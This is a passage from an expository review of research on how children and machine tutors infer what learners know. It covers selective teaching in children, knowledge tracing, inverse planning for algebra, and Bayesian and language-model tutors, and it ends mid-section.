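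The researchers also prompted teachers directly during practice. Some had to mark three links that the learner might not know before choosing one to reveal. This improved their teaching, and they still taught better in the test, when they no longer had to mark anything. Others had to mark three links connected to the most valuable circles, which pushed them towards the heuristic and could lower their test scores. With either kind of marking, the choice of practice maps no longer made a difference.

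This is better evidence than a good fit to the model, because it shows what happens when people do infer what the learner knows. Many of those who use the heuristic can apparently make this inference but don't until something makes them, which Harootonian and colleagues attribute to the mental effort involved. The benefit lasted for only five maps in the same session, though, and no one has shown that a similar exercise would still affect a teacher's lessons a week later. The learner's knowledge is also unusually easy to infer, because she has gaps but no false beliefs, never makes a slip and always wants as many points as possible.

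Learners may care which strategy a teacher uses. Harootonian and colleagues cite *Teaching without thinking* (2024), by Bass, Espinoza and colleagues, for the finding that learners penalize instruction that doesn't seem tailored to them. They have some reason to, since a pupil who gets the same explanation as everyone else can't conclude that the teacher thinks she needs it. But a lesson can look tailored even when the teacher has inferred nothing about the learner. The reward heuristic, for example, picks a different link on each map. Some learners also don't object to uniform teaching, such as a pup that gets a stingless scorpion like every other pup its age.

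### What the shortcut costs

A teacher can do without a model of the learner's mind when something easy to observe can replace it. Age works for teaching meerkat pups, because pups of the same age have had much the same practice. Schools also rely on age when they introduce carrying in arithmetic to every class in the same school year. Pupils who know when they are lost can set the pace, as a follower ant does for its leader. If a pupil can correct a mistake once he knows he has made it, the teacher only has to tell him that he is wrong.

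Otherwise, her loss depends on how good the standard lesson is. In the subtraction example, a teacher who explained borrowing from the beginning without first setting 81 − 38 lost at most 1.6, and in a busy class that may be the right decision. But if the standard lesson were worth only 3 instead of 8, because a child with a faulty procedure thinks he can already borrow and stops listening, she would lose about 6.6 by skipping the question.

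A less demanding kind of mind-reading is to track which facts the other person also knows, without representing the content of his beliefs. Using a simple formal model, Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) find that this is often the best strategy for predicting other people well with little mental effort. Even their more sophisticated simulated agents represent beliefs only when they have to.

A teacher who did this would know that one pupil has learned to carry and another hasn't, which is enough for most decisions about what to cover next. In the graph task it would be enough for every decision, because the learner's only problem is links she doesn't know. The tutors in the circulation study may have been so much better at spotting gaps than wrong ideas because they were keeping this kind of record, and a record of which facts a pupil knows can't show a faulty rule. The boy's teacher could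 have marked carrying as "not learned" and taught it again without finding out what he was doing instead.

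## How the ability develops in children

Children start helping other people learn long before they pass the false-belief task, in which they have to predict what someone with out-of-date information will do. This suggests that some teaching doesn't depend on reasoning about false beliefs. But the way children teach changes a great deal between the ages of three and six, when they also come to understand false beliefs, and many psychologists think this understanding helps make them better teachers.

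### From pointing to explaining

The first signs appear in infancy. Brandl and colleagues describe experiments in which children of 18 and 24 months saw that an adult was about to look for something in the wrong place, and pointed to the right place before the adult made the mistake. *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* cites evidence that even 12-month-olds take account of what other people know when informing them. To do this, infants may only need to track who knows what, without representing what anyone believes.

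By age three, children will teach a game if asked. *Cognitive Mechanisms Associated with Children's Selective Teaching* (Corriveau, Ronfard and Cui, 2017) reviews the research on how they do it. In a 2002 study by Strauss, Ziv and Stein, three-year-olds mostly demonstrated the game, while five-year-olds explained the rules. The researchers also asked the children how they knew that their pupil had learned. Five-year-olds mentioned how the pupil played. Three-year-olds said that they had taught him, and took that as sufficient proof that he had learned.

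Adults can make the same mistake, as the tutors who taught the circulation of the blood apparently did.

Children learn to adjust their help during a lesson at a later age. Corriveau and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Wood and others in which 24% of five-year-olds and 68% of seven-year-olds gave more support when the learner struggled and less when the learner did well.

Ronfard and Corriveau (2016) tested whether preschoolers could tell what a learner knew from the learner's mistakes. The children learned a game with two rules: use the red piece, not the black one, and put it inside the square. They then watched four puppets play. One got everything right, one used the wrong piece, one put the right piece in the wrong place, and one made both mistakes. The children judged whether each puppet knew everything, some things or nothing about the game, and taught the three that had made mistakes.

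| | Three-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Judged that the puppets with one mistake knew more than the puppet with two | 0% | 26% |
| Told a puppet both what to do and what not to do | 9% | 42% |
| Taught a puppet only the rule it had broken | 0% | 26% |

Children who were better at judging what the puppets knew gave more precise help, whatever their age. But even at five, most children treated one mistake and two mistakes alike.

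This was also about the easiest kind of diagnosis. With two rules, a puppet can know both, neither, or only one of them, and each mistake shows which rule is missing. A child would find the boy with the carrying rule far harder to diagnose. Corriveau and colleagues accept that the games in this research are simple, and suggest that harder teaching may need a more advanced understanding of minds, such as knowing that two people can interpret the same evidence differently.

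### Understanding that a teacher can be wrong

Children learn who needs teaching before they learn that a teacher can be wrong about who needs it. *Young Children's Understanding of Teaching and Learning and Their Theory of Mind* (Wang, Wang and Chui, 2017) summarises a 2004 study in which Ziv and Frye told children stories about teachers. Three-year-olds already said that the person who knows something should teach the person who doesn't, and they ignored distractions such as which person was older.

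Other stories involved a teacher who overestimated what the learner knew. For example, a teacher who wrongly thinks that a boy can already carry probably won't teach him carrying, even though he needs the lesson. Only five-year-olds who had passed the false-belief task predicted that the teacher would act on what she believed. Scores on these stories had a modest correlation of 0.31 with scores on the false-belief task after allowing for age, which means that one score accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. A French study also found a modest correlation, of 0.23.

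Young children are unsure what counts as teaching or learning. When they hear a story in which someone copies a person who doesn't know anyone is watching, three-year-olds say that the person being copied was trying to teach. Wang and Frye (2021), in *When a Circle Becomes the Letter O*, told 75 children aged four to six about two characters who each draw a circle. A teacher tells one of them that it is the letter O, and the other never finds out. When asked who had learned to write an O, the younger children picked more or less at random. Children with better theory of mind did better on stories with familiar content like this one, but the correlation was no longer significant once Wang and Frye allowed for age.

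A child who doesn't realize that teachers can be wrong about their pupils presumably has little reason to check what his own pupil knows. This would explain why three-year-olds are satisfied once they have taught.

### Choosing what to show

Some of the best evidence that young children try to influence what a learner believes comes from asking them to mislead someone. In *Controlling the message* (2015), Rhodes and colleagues showed three- to six-year-olds a toy that worked with any block. The children then picked two blocks to show a puppet, either to teach her how the toy worked or to trick her into thinking that only red blocks would work. Of the 32 children asked to teach, 20 picked the pair that best showed the truth, and 18 of the 32 asked to trick her picked the most misleading pair. Guessing would have produced the right choice at most a third of the time. A simple rule such as "show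 her something that works" could produce good teaching, but it wouldn't lead children to pick different blocks when the goal was to deceive.

Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon (2020) found that children also consider whether a lesson is worth giving, as the toy choices at Stanford's nursery school illustrate. Corriveau and colleagues describe a related finding that children are less likely to pass on something they were taught if they think the learner could discover it without help.

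*Children's Selective Teaching and Informing* (Qiu, Park and colleagues, 2024) combined 28 studies of 2,716 children aged two to seven. The children favoured information that would help the listener, by an average of just under 0.6 standard deviations. They were more selective when someone had asked them to teach than when they were just talking. Only the children aged four and over chose what would most help a particular learner.

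This is compatible with infants pointing things out to an ignorant adult, because an infant only has to see that the adult is missing a fact, while the children in these studies had to choose between several things to say. Qiu and colleagues point out that the change at four coincides with the development of false-belief understanding. But language, memory and self-control also improve quickly at that age, so the timing alone is weak evidence that theory of mind is responsible.

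### Does theory of mind make the difference?

Better evidence comes from comparing children who understand false beliefs with children who do not. In a 2015 study that Corriveau and colleagues describe, three- to six-year-olds played a game with two puppets. The researchers said that one puppet knew how to play and the other had never seen the game. Both puppets hesitated and said "I wonder what I should do."

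Only about half of the children taught at all. Theory of mind made a difference to how they taught, but not to whether they did. Some children taught only the novice, or helped the novice at once and the expert only after it had hesitated twice. Of these selective teachers, 90% had passed the false-belief task, compared with about 30% of those who treated both puppets alike. Corriveau and colleagues add that 30% of the children who passed the task were still unselective. These figures imply that about 70% of the teachers who passed were selective, compared with about 10% of those who failed. False-belief understanding therefore seems close to necessary for this kind of selective teaching, but it isn't enough on its own.

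The same study is often cited against theory of mind because, although all the children could say which puppet knew the game, as a group they were no more likely to teach the novice than the expert. However, the expert had just wondered aloud what to do, and even an expert can forget a rule, so it was not unreasonable for the children to answer.

In a 2016 study by Kim and others, three- to six-year-olds sometimes preferred to give information to a knowledgeable partner, even after she had said she already knew it. Perhaps they wanted to share it with someone who would appreciate it. Whatever the reason, knowing that someone is ignorant doesn't by itself make a child want to teach her.

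#### The sibling study

The largest reported effect comes from a study in China, Cao and Pang's *The influence of children's theory of mind and sibling relationship quality* (2026). They visited 34 families in which a firstborn aged six to twelve taught a sibling aged three to six to build LEGO models from pictures and match Chinese characters to pictures. They counted how often the older child used what they call cognitive strategies, such as giving a hint or an explanation while the younger one did the work.

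The older child's theory of mind accounted for 48% of the variance in these strategies on the LEGO task and 44% on the language task. It was not significantly related to how often the older child demonstrated or described what to do. These results fit the idea that theory of mind mainly helps a teacher respond to a learner.

But the figure of 48% is probably too high, because Cao and Pang entered theory of mind as the only predictor, and a twelve-year-old will usually be better than a six-year-old at both reading minds and giving hints. If age had a correlation of 0.6 with each (an invented figure), theory of mind would add only about 18% to what age already explains. The sample was also small. With 34 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 70%, even before considering age. The study also counted what the teachers did, not how much the younger children learned.

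The quality of the siblings' relationship accounted for 26% of the variance in cognitive strategies on the LEGO task. A child who likes his sister may be more patient with her, even if he doesn't understand her any better.

#### Self-control and attention

Teaching also takes executive function, a set of abilities that includes attention, working memory and impulse control. A child teaching a board game has to remember the rules, watch the pupil and resist moving the pupil's pieces.

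Davis-Unger and Carlson (2008) tested children aged three and a half to five and a half on three theory-of-mind tasks and five executive-function tasks. They taught each child a board game and had the child teach it to an adult. Scores on each set of tasks predicted how well the children taught, after allowing for age, sex and memory. When the researchers included both sets in the same analysis, only executive function still predicted how well the children taught.

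Brandl and colleagues take this as evidence that general abilities matter more than mind-reading, and they may be right about this game. But the teaching score combined the number of rules taught and errors noticed with the time spent and the range of strategies used, and a child can spend a long time teaching without any insight into the pupil. The two abilities also overlap, because the false-belief task itself takes some self-control. When predictors overlap, the better-measured one tends to look more important, and the study used five tasks to measure executive function and three to measure theory of mind.

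#### Spotting a teacher who isn't thinking

Children's theory of mind also seems to affect how they judge other people's teaching. In *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) showed 178 children aged three to seven two videos, each of a different teacher commenting on three students' drawings. One teacher gave every student the same advice, such as to colour inside the lines, while the other gave each student different advice. The children couldn't see the drawings, so they couldn't tell whose advice was better.

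Nearly 74% of the children said the repetitive teacher was the one who wasn't really thinking, and 70% would rather learn from the other teacher. Children with better theory of mind were more likely to spot the repetitive teacher, after allowing for age. The effect was moderate. A child with a 70% chance of being right would have about a 79% chance with a theory-of-mind score one standard deviation higher. For comparison, the researchers also tested children's reasoning about what might have happened, but it did not help predict their answers once age was taken into account.

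After accounting for age, theory of mind did not clearly predict which teacher the children preferred to learn from. A second task, testing whether children explore a toy differently after deliberate teaching, did not produce the usual result online. The children were also watching lessons rather than giving them. They relied on a cue that can mislead, since the repetitive teacher might have looked carefully at three drawings and found the same fault in each.

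#### Training children to teach

Correlations like these can't show what causes what. Theory of mind may improve teaching, practice at teaching may improve theory of mind, or something else may improve both. To find out, Bass, Bonawitz and colleagues trained children to choose evidence for a learner (*I know what you need to know*, 2017).

The researchers tested 61 preschoolers, who were just under four years old on average. Forty scored below two out of three on false-belief questions, and the researchers randomly assigned 22 of these children to training and 18 to a control group. The training ran twice a week for six weeks and used two tasks.

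In one task, the child saw a picture of a white fork, called a "dax", and learned that "dax" means fork. An adult playing the learner said the word could mean "fork", "white" or "white fork". The child then had to teach her the meaning using only pictures. The white fork by itself fits all three meanings, but adding a black fork as another example rules out "white" and "white fork". If the word meant "white fork" instead, the child would have to show that a black fork and a white spoon were not daxes. The other task was similar, but used toys with two parts, such as a bell and a wheel, either or both of which might turn the toy on.

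When a child gave too little evidence, the adult thought aloud about what was still possible. For example, she might say that the bell could work by itself and ask the child to teach her. The adults who taught strangers about the block machine never got this kind of feedback.

Children with better false-belief understanding chose better evidence, even after controlling for age and for scores on a test of whether they understood that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change their number. Those whose false-belief understanding improved more during the six weeks also did better on the teaching tasks. The researchers said they had "tentative" evidence that the training itself improved theory of mind. *Children's developing theory of mind and pedagogical evidence selection*, a fuller version by Bass, Gopnik and colleagues, reports that theory of mind improved in the trained children but not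 in the control group.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than a correlation, but with 40 children, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a training effect only if the effect was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. It is also unclear which part of the training helped. Besides practising teaching, the children spent six weeks listening to an adult describe what she did and didn't know, which might improve their theory of mind even if they never taught anything.

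The researchers trained children in teaching and measured their theory of mind. The experiment therefore supports the idea that teaching helps children understand minds, but leaves open whether understanding minds makes them better teachers. To test that, researchers would have to train children in false-belief understanding and then see how they teach.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They tested about 200 children in Hong Kong and the United States on 16 stories about teaching and learning and on two theory-of-mind tasks. A statistical model in which understanding teaching leads to theory of mind fit the results better than one in which theory of mind leads to understanding teaching. But they tested each child only once, so this is weak evidence about which comes first. The stories also tested children's understanding of teaching, which may not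 match how well they teach.

### Growing up in different places

Most of this research comes from wealthy societies where children go to school early, and the timetable is different elsewhere. Brandl and colleagues report that, until about age eight, children in rural Vanuatu taught a game mainly by giving short commands and having the learner join in. Explanations became common only from age nine. Maya children who look after younger siblings also rely on commands at first, and start to explain more at six or seven.

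Most of the children in Vanuatu, aged four to eleven, also treated having taught the pupil as evidence that the pupil had learned. Brandl and colleagues connect this with a local view of knowledge as something people possess and learners absorb from the right authorities. Theory of mind alone is unlikely to explain such a long delay. According to Corriveau and colleagues, false-belief understanding appears at around four in every culture tested, although Wang and colleagues cite studies that found it later in Japan and Hong Kong.

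Experience with other children may matter within a society as well. In a Dutch study, five-year-olds spent longer at the important places in a screen-based game when they thought their partner was a toddler. Those who had spent more time in nursery adjusted better. Children elsewhere may get more of this practice. Hadza and BaYaka children, who grow up in African hunter-gatherer societies, learn more from other children's teaching than from adults'. Qiu and Moll (2022) argue that theories of cultural evolution have neglected children's teaching and treat children almost entirely as the ones being taught.

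*The development of children's teaching varies by cultural input* (2025) comes closest to separating culture from theory of mind. It compared 52 American children with 94 Chinese children, aged three to seven, using the game with the red and black pieces. About half of the Chinese children went to a traditional preschool, where teachers mostly instructed the whole class. The rest went to a more Western-style preschool.

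All three groups of children were about equally good at judging what the puppets knew and at the false-belief task. But children from the traditional preschool had only about half the odds of either other group of adapting their teaching to a puppet's mistakes. The Chinese children at the Western-style preschool taught much like the Americans.

Across the groups, each extra point children scored on a three-point scale for judging the puppets' knowledge roughly doubled the odds that they would tailor the lesson. Passing the false-belief task had no clear effect on tailoring, though it did predict whether children contrasted the right move with the wrong one. The lack of a clear effect on tailoring makes sense, because the puppets mostly needed a rule they didn't know, and a child could work out which one without thinking about false beliefs. A child could even get full marks for judging the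 puppets' knowledge just by counting their mistakes.

The preschools may not be the whole explanation. The study compared only one traditional preschool with one Western-style preschool, and parents who choose different schools may also teach differently at home. The scoring also favoured one idea of good teaching. A child who explained both rules to a puppet that had broken only one got no credit for tailoring the lesson. Explaining both may still have been reasonable, because the other rule takes only a few seconds to explain and the puppet might have followed it by luck.

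## Machines with an explicit model of the learner

A child who teaches a younger sibling can draw on years of dealing with other people. The researchers who built the first machine tutors had to spell out what such a teacher does without noticing. An artificial teacher that reasons about its pupil needs:

- a source of hypotheses about what the learner wants, knows and wrongly believes
- a model of how each hypothesis would show in the learner's behaviour
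- a way to update its confidence in each hypothesis as evidence comes in
- a rule for choosing what to do next

The subtraction example had all four, with two faulty procedures as the hypotheses and Bayes' rule to do the updating.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls Bayesian methods the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about other minds, so there is fairly wide agreement on how to update hypotheses about a learner. Systems differ more in where those hypotheses come from. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should start from its own way of thinking. A tutor that did this would start by assuming that the learner knows what it knows, an error called the curse of knowledge.

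### Catalogues of errors

The oldest solution is to list the errors learners make. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton did this in their 1978 work on BUGGY, the program behind the game with the hidden faulty rule. They treated each error as a change to the correct procedure. Each altered procedure is a hypothesis about what a child is doing, and it also predicts the child's answers, because a computer can run it on any sum.

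Even a short procedure can go wrong in many ways. If it has ten steps and each step has three faulty versions, there are 30 single errors and 405 pairs of errors in different steps. A computer can check all 435 possibilities against a page of homework in a moment, which no teacher could do. But it can't find an error in a step that its model leaves out.

Researchers later made similar lists for algebra, where they call the faulty rules mal-rules. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, turned such lists into a program that solves 16 types of equation, either correctly or with one of 20 misconceptions. Here is what some of those rules do to 2(x + 3) = 10, where x should be 2:

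| What the pupil does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Multiplies only the first term in the bracket, so 2x + 3 = 10 | 3.5 |
| Adds the 2 instead of multiplying, so 2 + x + 3 = 10 | 5 |
| Joins unlike terms, so 2x + 6 becomes 8x | 1.25 |
| Divides the wrong way round, so 2x = 4 gives 2/4 | 0.5 |
| Multiplies only the second term in the bracket, so x + 6 = 10 | 4 |
| Forgets to divide, so 2x = 4 gives x = 4 | 4 |

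The last two rules both give 4, much as two subtraction errors both gave 33 for 50 − 23.

*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gives a neater example of the same problem. A pupil writes (−2)² = −4. He may have squared the 2 and put the minus sign back, or he may have multiplied −2 by 2. For whole numbers and powers of two or more, this is the only problem of its kind on which both rules give the same wrong answer. Asking for (−3)² separates them, because the first rule gives −9, the second gives −6, and the right answer is 9. Asking for (−2)³ would be less careful, because the first rule gives the correct answer, −8, and the tutor might conclude that the pupil had nothing left to learn.

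A catalogue also needs priors, because some errors are much more common than others. Liu and colleagues cite Payne and Squibb's finding that the frequencies of algebra errors are heavily skewed even within one school. A given teacher will therefore hardly ever meet many of the rules in the catalogue, and these are the ones a teacher is least likely to think of unaided.

### Knowledge tracing

A tutoring program can also do without the pupil's rule altogether. Knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson described in 1994, estimates the probability that a student has mastered a skill and revises it after every answer. It considers only two hypotheses: either the student has mastered the skill or she hasn't. The calculation uses four numbers:

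- $L$, the current probability that she has mastered the skill
- $s$, the chance of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from someone who has mastered it
- $g$, the chance of a lucky guess, meaning a right answer from someone who hasn't
- $t$, the chance that someone who hasn't mastered it learns it at this step

The first stage is Bayes' rule. After a right answer or a wrong one, the probability of mastery becomes

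$$P(L \mid \text{right}) = \frac{L(1-s)}{L(1-s) + (1-L)g} \qquad P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{Ls}{Ls + (1-L)(1-g)}$$

The second stage allows for what she may have learned from the exercise:

$$L_{\text{next}} = P(L \mid \text{answer}) + \big(1 - P(L \mid \text{answer})\big)\,t$$

Suppose the probability that a learner has mastered a skill is 0.4, with a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1. A right answer raises the probability to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The chance that she has just learned the skill adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, so the new estimate is 0.775. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.17.

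The rule for acting on the estimate can be as simple as setting more exercises until it passes a threshold such as 0.95. All this takes a few multiplications and uses only whether the student's answers are right or wrong. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes knowledge tracing as effective at predicting how students will do on structured exercises, though it doesn't capture open-ended conversation.

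But a single number for mastery doesn't show what the student is doing wrong. Suppose two children start at 0.4 and both get 50 − 23 and 70 − 46 wrong, one using the smaller-from-larger rule and the other using the copying rule. Both estimates fall to 0.12, and so would the estimate for a child who had never heard of borrowing. As Liu and colleagues put it, these methods track whether students answer correctly, not why they answer incorrectly.

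The estimate can also be badly wrong. Suppose the child with the copying rule practises on sums that have no zeros on top and gets three right in a row. The estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.775, then 0.945, then 0.99, so the program marks subtraction as mastered and moves on. It treated his right answers as the result of either mastery or luck, but they came from a faulty procedure that works on every sum of this kind.

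A designer could prevent this by tracking subtraction from zero as a separate skill, but only if she already knew that children go wrong there. Knowledge tracing therefore still needs a catalogue of errors, which the person who divides the subject into skills has to supply.

### Inverse planning in algebra lessons

Rafferty and Griffiths built a program that reads every line of a student's work on an equation, using the same mathematics as in the example of the woman walking to the station. The state is the equation at each stage, and the actions are moving a term, combining terms, multiplying, dividing, multiplying out a bracket and stopping. Students can take these actions in any order, and they don't have to correct one line before going on to the next.

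It describes each student with six numbers. Four measure tendencies to make particular errors with the rules of algebra, such as moving a term across the equals sign without changing its sign, so that 2x + 3 = 6 becomes 2x = 6 + 3. The fifth is how often the student makes an arithmetic mistake. The sixth is β from the softmax choice rule, which here measures how efficiently the student plans a solution.

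It helps to separate errors in algebra from errors in arithmetic. In *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths reproduce a solution in which the learner correctly multiplied out a bracket, gathered the terms and reached 14 = 78x + 20, but then worked out 14 − 20 as −7. A program that checks only the final answer would record a failure at algebra, although every algebraic step was right.

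In simulations, the program recovered five of the six numbers with a median error below 0.1. Rafferty and Griffiths then recruited people online to solve twenty equations. The program could interpret over 98% of their steps, and its estimates of their arithmetic errors correlated with their scores on a separate arithmetic worksheet. This correlation supports the program's estimates of one of the six numbers, but the worksheet scores can't show whether it was right about the other five.

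Rafferty and Griffiths point out that a very low β could mean that the student plans badly or that the model doesn't fit the student's work. A program that reports β separately at least gives a teacher a reason to look at the student's work again.

The same approach works for fractions. In *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths used two existing datasets to estimate how strongly students tended towards two mal-rules. The estimates were consistent with the judgements of people who had read the students' work.

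#### Does the diagnosis help anyone?

A correct diagnosis is useful only if it leads to better teaching. To test whether a program's diagnoses did, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths had learners solve equations and take a test, return for a feedback activity on one skill, and return again for another test. The activity included an explanation, a Khan Academy video and practice with gradually less help. Some learners got feedback on a skill the program had chosen for them, and others on a skill chosen at random.

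Both groups improved by about the same amount. But among learners who had mastered some skills and not others, those who received targeted feedback improved more.

This makes sense because diagnosis can only help learners who lack some of the skills but not all of them. If there are five skills, a learner who lacks all five will benefit whichever one the program picks, and a learner who lacks none won't benefit from any. For a learner who lacks exactly one, a random choice will miss it four times out of five. Still, a difference within a subgroup is weaker evidence than a difference overall, because there are many ways to divide a sample and one of them may show an effect by chance.

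### A teacher with the wrong model

In the feedback study, a poor diagnosis did little more than waste one of a learner's sessions. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023) measured the harm from a wrong learner model more directly, using simulated teachers and learners, in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*.

The learner moves around a grid that contains keys and doors in four colours. Its goal is to open one of the doors, and it has to fetch the matching key first. Some learners see the whole grid, and others see only a small square in front of them. The teacher watches the learner in a small grid and uses Bayes' rule to infer which door is the goal and how far the learner can see. Then it chooses a demonstration to show the learner for a much larger grid of nine rooms.

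Longer demonstrations reveal more but carry a larger penalty. A learner scores up to 1 for opening its door quickly and 0 if it never opens it. The penalty for the demonstration, which can be as high as 0.6, is subtracted from that score. The teacher uses the expected-gain rule to choose a demonstration, averaging over every goal the learner might have and everything it might see.

Grislain and colleagues compared two teachers of this kind. One had an exact model of learners' behaviour, including how they explore. The other's model combined one known fact, that learners take a short route to their goal, with the assumption that they wander at random until they know where it is. The table gives average scores after the teacher had watched either a full journey or its first ten actions.

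| Teacher | Narrowest view, full journey | Narrowest view, ten actions | Full view, full journey | Full view, ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told everything about the learner | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Infers, with the right model of behaviour | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Infers, with an approximate model | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Gives everyone the demonstration with the best average score | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
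| Shows everyone every key and door | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

For learners who saw little, even the approximate model was much better than no model when there was plenty of evidence. With only ten observed actions, it was worse than treating all learners alike. Its demonstrations for the learners with the narrowest view had a slightly negative net benefit.

In one case, the teacher with the approximate model misread a learner that wanted the purple door and could see only nearby squares. The learner happened to move towards the yellow key while exploring, and the teacher concluded that the learner wanted the yellow door and could see the whole grid.

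An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher assumes that a lost learner picks one of three moves at random, while a learner that can see the yellow key nearly always moves towards it. Each step towards the key then roughly triples the odds that the learner wants yellow, so four steps multiply them by about 81. But the real learner was heading for a part of the grid it hadn't seen, and all four steps had that one cause. The teacher counted one piece of evidence four times, just as an observer might count a walker's regular errand as new evidence every day.

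The right model isn't a complete protection either. In a second experiment, the learner had to find three musical buttons on a toy with twenty. Some learners believed from the start that there were three, and others had no idea how many there were. These two kinds of learner could behave in exactly the same way, so the teacher could never be more than 50% sure which it had. Showing three buttons cost 0.09 and showing all twenty cost 0.6. A learner who expected three buttons needed to see only those three. The simulated novice pressed buttons at random unless it knew about all twenty, so after seeing three it would still succeed only 15% of the time. On even odds, the expected score is

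$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.15 - 0.09 \approx 0.49$$

for showing three and 0.4 for showing all of them. The teacher therefore showed three, which was the right bet and left the novices almost no better off. These teachers couldn't ask questions. A question that revealed which learner it was would have been worth up to 0.17.

### Students with unknown misconceptions

Grislain and colleagues' learners lacked information but had no misconceptions, whereas the students in *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) start with a misconception that the teacher has to discover. In each round, the teacher sets a problem, the student guesses the answer and the teacher reveals the right one. The teacher can't explain anything, so it can help only by choosing the next problem well.

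The simulated students learned by Bayes' rule and came in several types. In fractions, one type kept the common denominator when multiplying, as if adding, and got 2/5 for 1/5 × 2/5. Another added the numerators and denominators separately, as if multiplying, and got 2/6 for 1/2 + 1/4. In English verbs, each of four types was missing one past-tense pattern, such as the one that turns "cry" into "cried".

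The third task used a made-up function called "wug". It was undefined for some numbers, and for the rest it multiplied the number by one constant and added another. In one version, wug was undefined for odd numbers and otherwise gave 3x + 8. One type of student was wrong about when wug was undefined, and the other had the wrong number to add.

Ross and Andreas's own teacher, ATOM, first finds the type of student that best explains the guesses so far. Then it picks the example that would most increase that student's belief in the right answer. This is simpler than the expected-gain rule because ATOM uses only the most likely type instead of averaging over all of them. ATOM never sets a problem just to find out the student's type, but it still gets some diagnostic information because the student guesses before every answer.

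They compared ATOM with a teacher that picked examples at random, one that chose a student type at the start and never revised that choice, and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. GPT-4's instructions described the possible student types and told it to work out which one it was teaching.

With simulated students, ATOM did almost as well as a teacher that knew the student's type from the start. GPT-4 did better than random examples, but worse than ATOM and even the teacher with the fixed guess.

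When GPT-4 was asked at the end which type of student it had taught, it was always right about verbs, right 67% of the time about fractions and 53% about wug, where there were only two types to choose from. Its accuracy on wug fell from 64% after ten examples to 53% after forty, even though it had more evidence. By then most students had learned the function and were answering correctly. GPT-4 seems to have given too much weight to these recent answers, although the question was about how the student had started.

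GPT-4 also adapted its examples less. A student might think, for example, that wug is undefined for multiples of 3, when it is really undefined for odd numbers. Both rules give the same result for 4 and for 9, so only numbers such as 5 and 6 can show her that she is wrong. ATOM chose such numbers about as early as a teacher that knew the student's type. GPT-4's choices looked much the same for both types of student unless it was told which type it was teaching.

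#### The same teachers with people

Ross and Andreas then recruited people online who had some programming experience and gave them ten minutes to work out what wug does. To create the misconceptions, they showed each person a note from a "Dr. Smith" with one correct hint and one wrong hint. Each teacher taught 110 people.

ATOM and GPT-4 did about equally well, and both did significantly better than random examples. All of the advantage came from people who were wrong about when wug was undefined. For those with the wrong constant, neither teacher was clearly better than random examples.

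ATOM was still better at diagnosis. It identified the type of student 71% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4, yet its students learned no faster. Ross and Andreas suggest that GPT-4's advantage was its choice of numbers. GPT-4 tended to start with small ones, while ATOM started with large ones because they rule out more possibilities. The constant was always between 1 and 9, so if 10 gives 38, the function must be 3x + 8, whereas if 2 gives 14, it could also be 4x + 6 or 5x + 4. But large numbers help in this way only if the student knows the range and uses it to rule out other functions. Most people probably find it easier to see a pattern in small numbers.

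So ATOM was better than GPT-4 at working out what its students believed, though its model of how they learned was less realistic. Ross and Andreas tried giving ATOM's diagnosis to GPT-4, but the combination did no better than either teacher alone.

The hints may also be a poor substitute for real misconceptions. Dr. Smith said in her note that she wasn't totally confident, and the instructions warned that she might be wrong. A pupil who has subtracted in the same faulty way for a year has had no such warning. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores reflect what it could do in 2024 and are a poor guide to current models.

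### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

ATOM could consider 4,158 possible versions of wug, but Ross and Andreas had to define them all in advance. Language models can remove this need because they were trained on a great deal of text about how people think and make mistakes. They can also teach without an added learner model, as in Harootonian and colleagues' graph task, but several recent systems use them mainly to supply hypotheses, which a Bayesian procedure then weighs.

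In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested a system called LAIP on a version of the food truck task, in which someone walks past an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one, finds the Japanese restaurant closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about what the person likes and judged how likely someone with each set of tastes would be to make each move. The system then combined these judgments using ordinary arithmetic.

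LAIP assigned a probability of 48% to the best hypothesis, that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o judged the same 20 hypotheses directly, it gave this one 1.2%, less than the 5% from an even split. Asking it to think step by step raised this to 12%. Two other prompting methods increased the probability assigned to a preference for Chinese food, apparently because the person ate it.

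Gelpí and colleagues also tested LAIP on 300 questions about what someone searching an apartment was looking for. LAIP got 67.5% right, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone and 74% for people. When the person in the scene had a false belief, LAIP got only 47% right, compared with 77% for people. This is discouraging for teaching because a misconception is a false belief.

It isn't clear how much of the gain would remain with current language models. When Gelpí and colleagues let the language model do the Bayesian arithmetic itself, several smaller models did worse, but GPT-4o did just as well. The benefit of doing the arithmetic outside the language model, at least, seems to shrink as models improve.

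#### Choosing what to reason about

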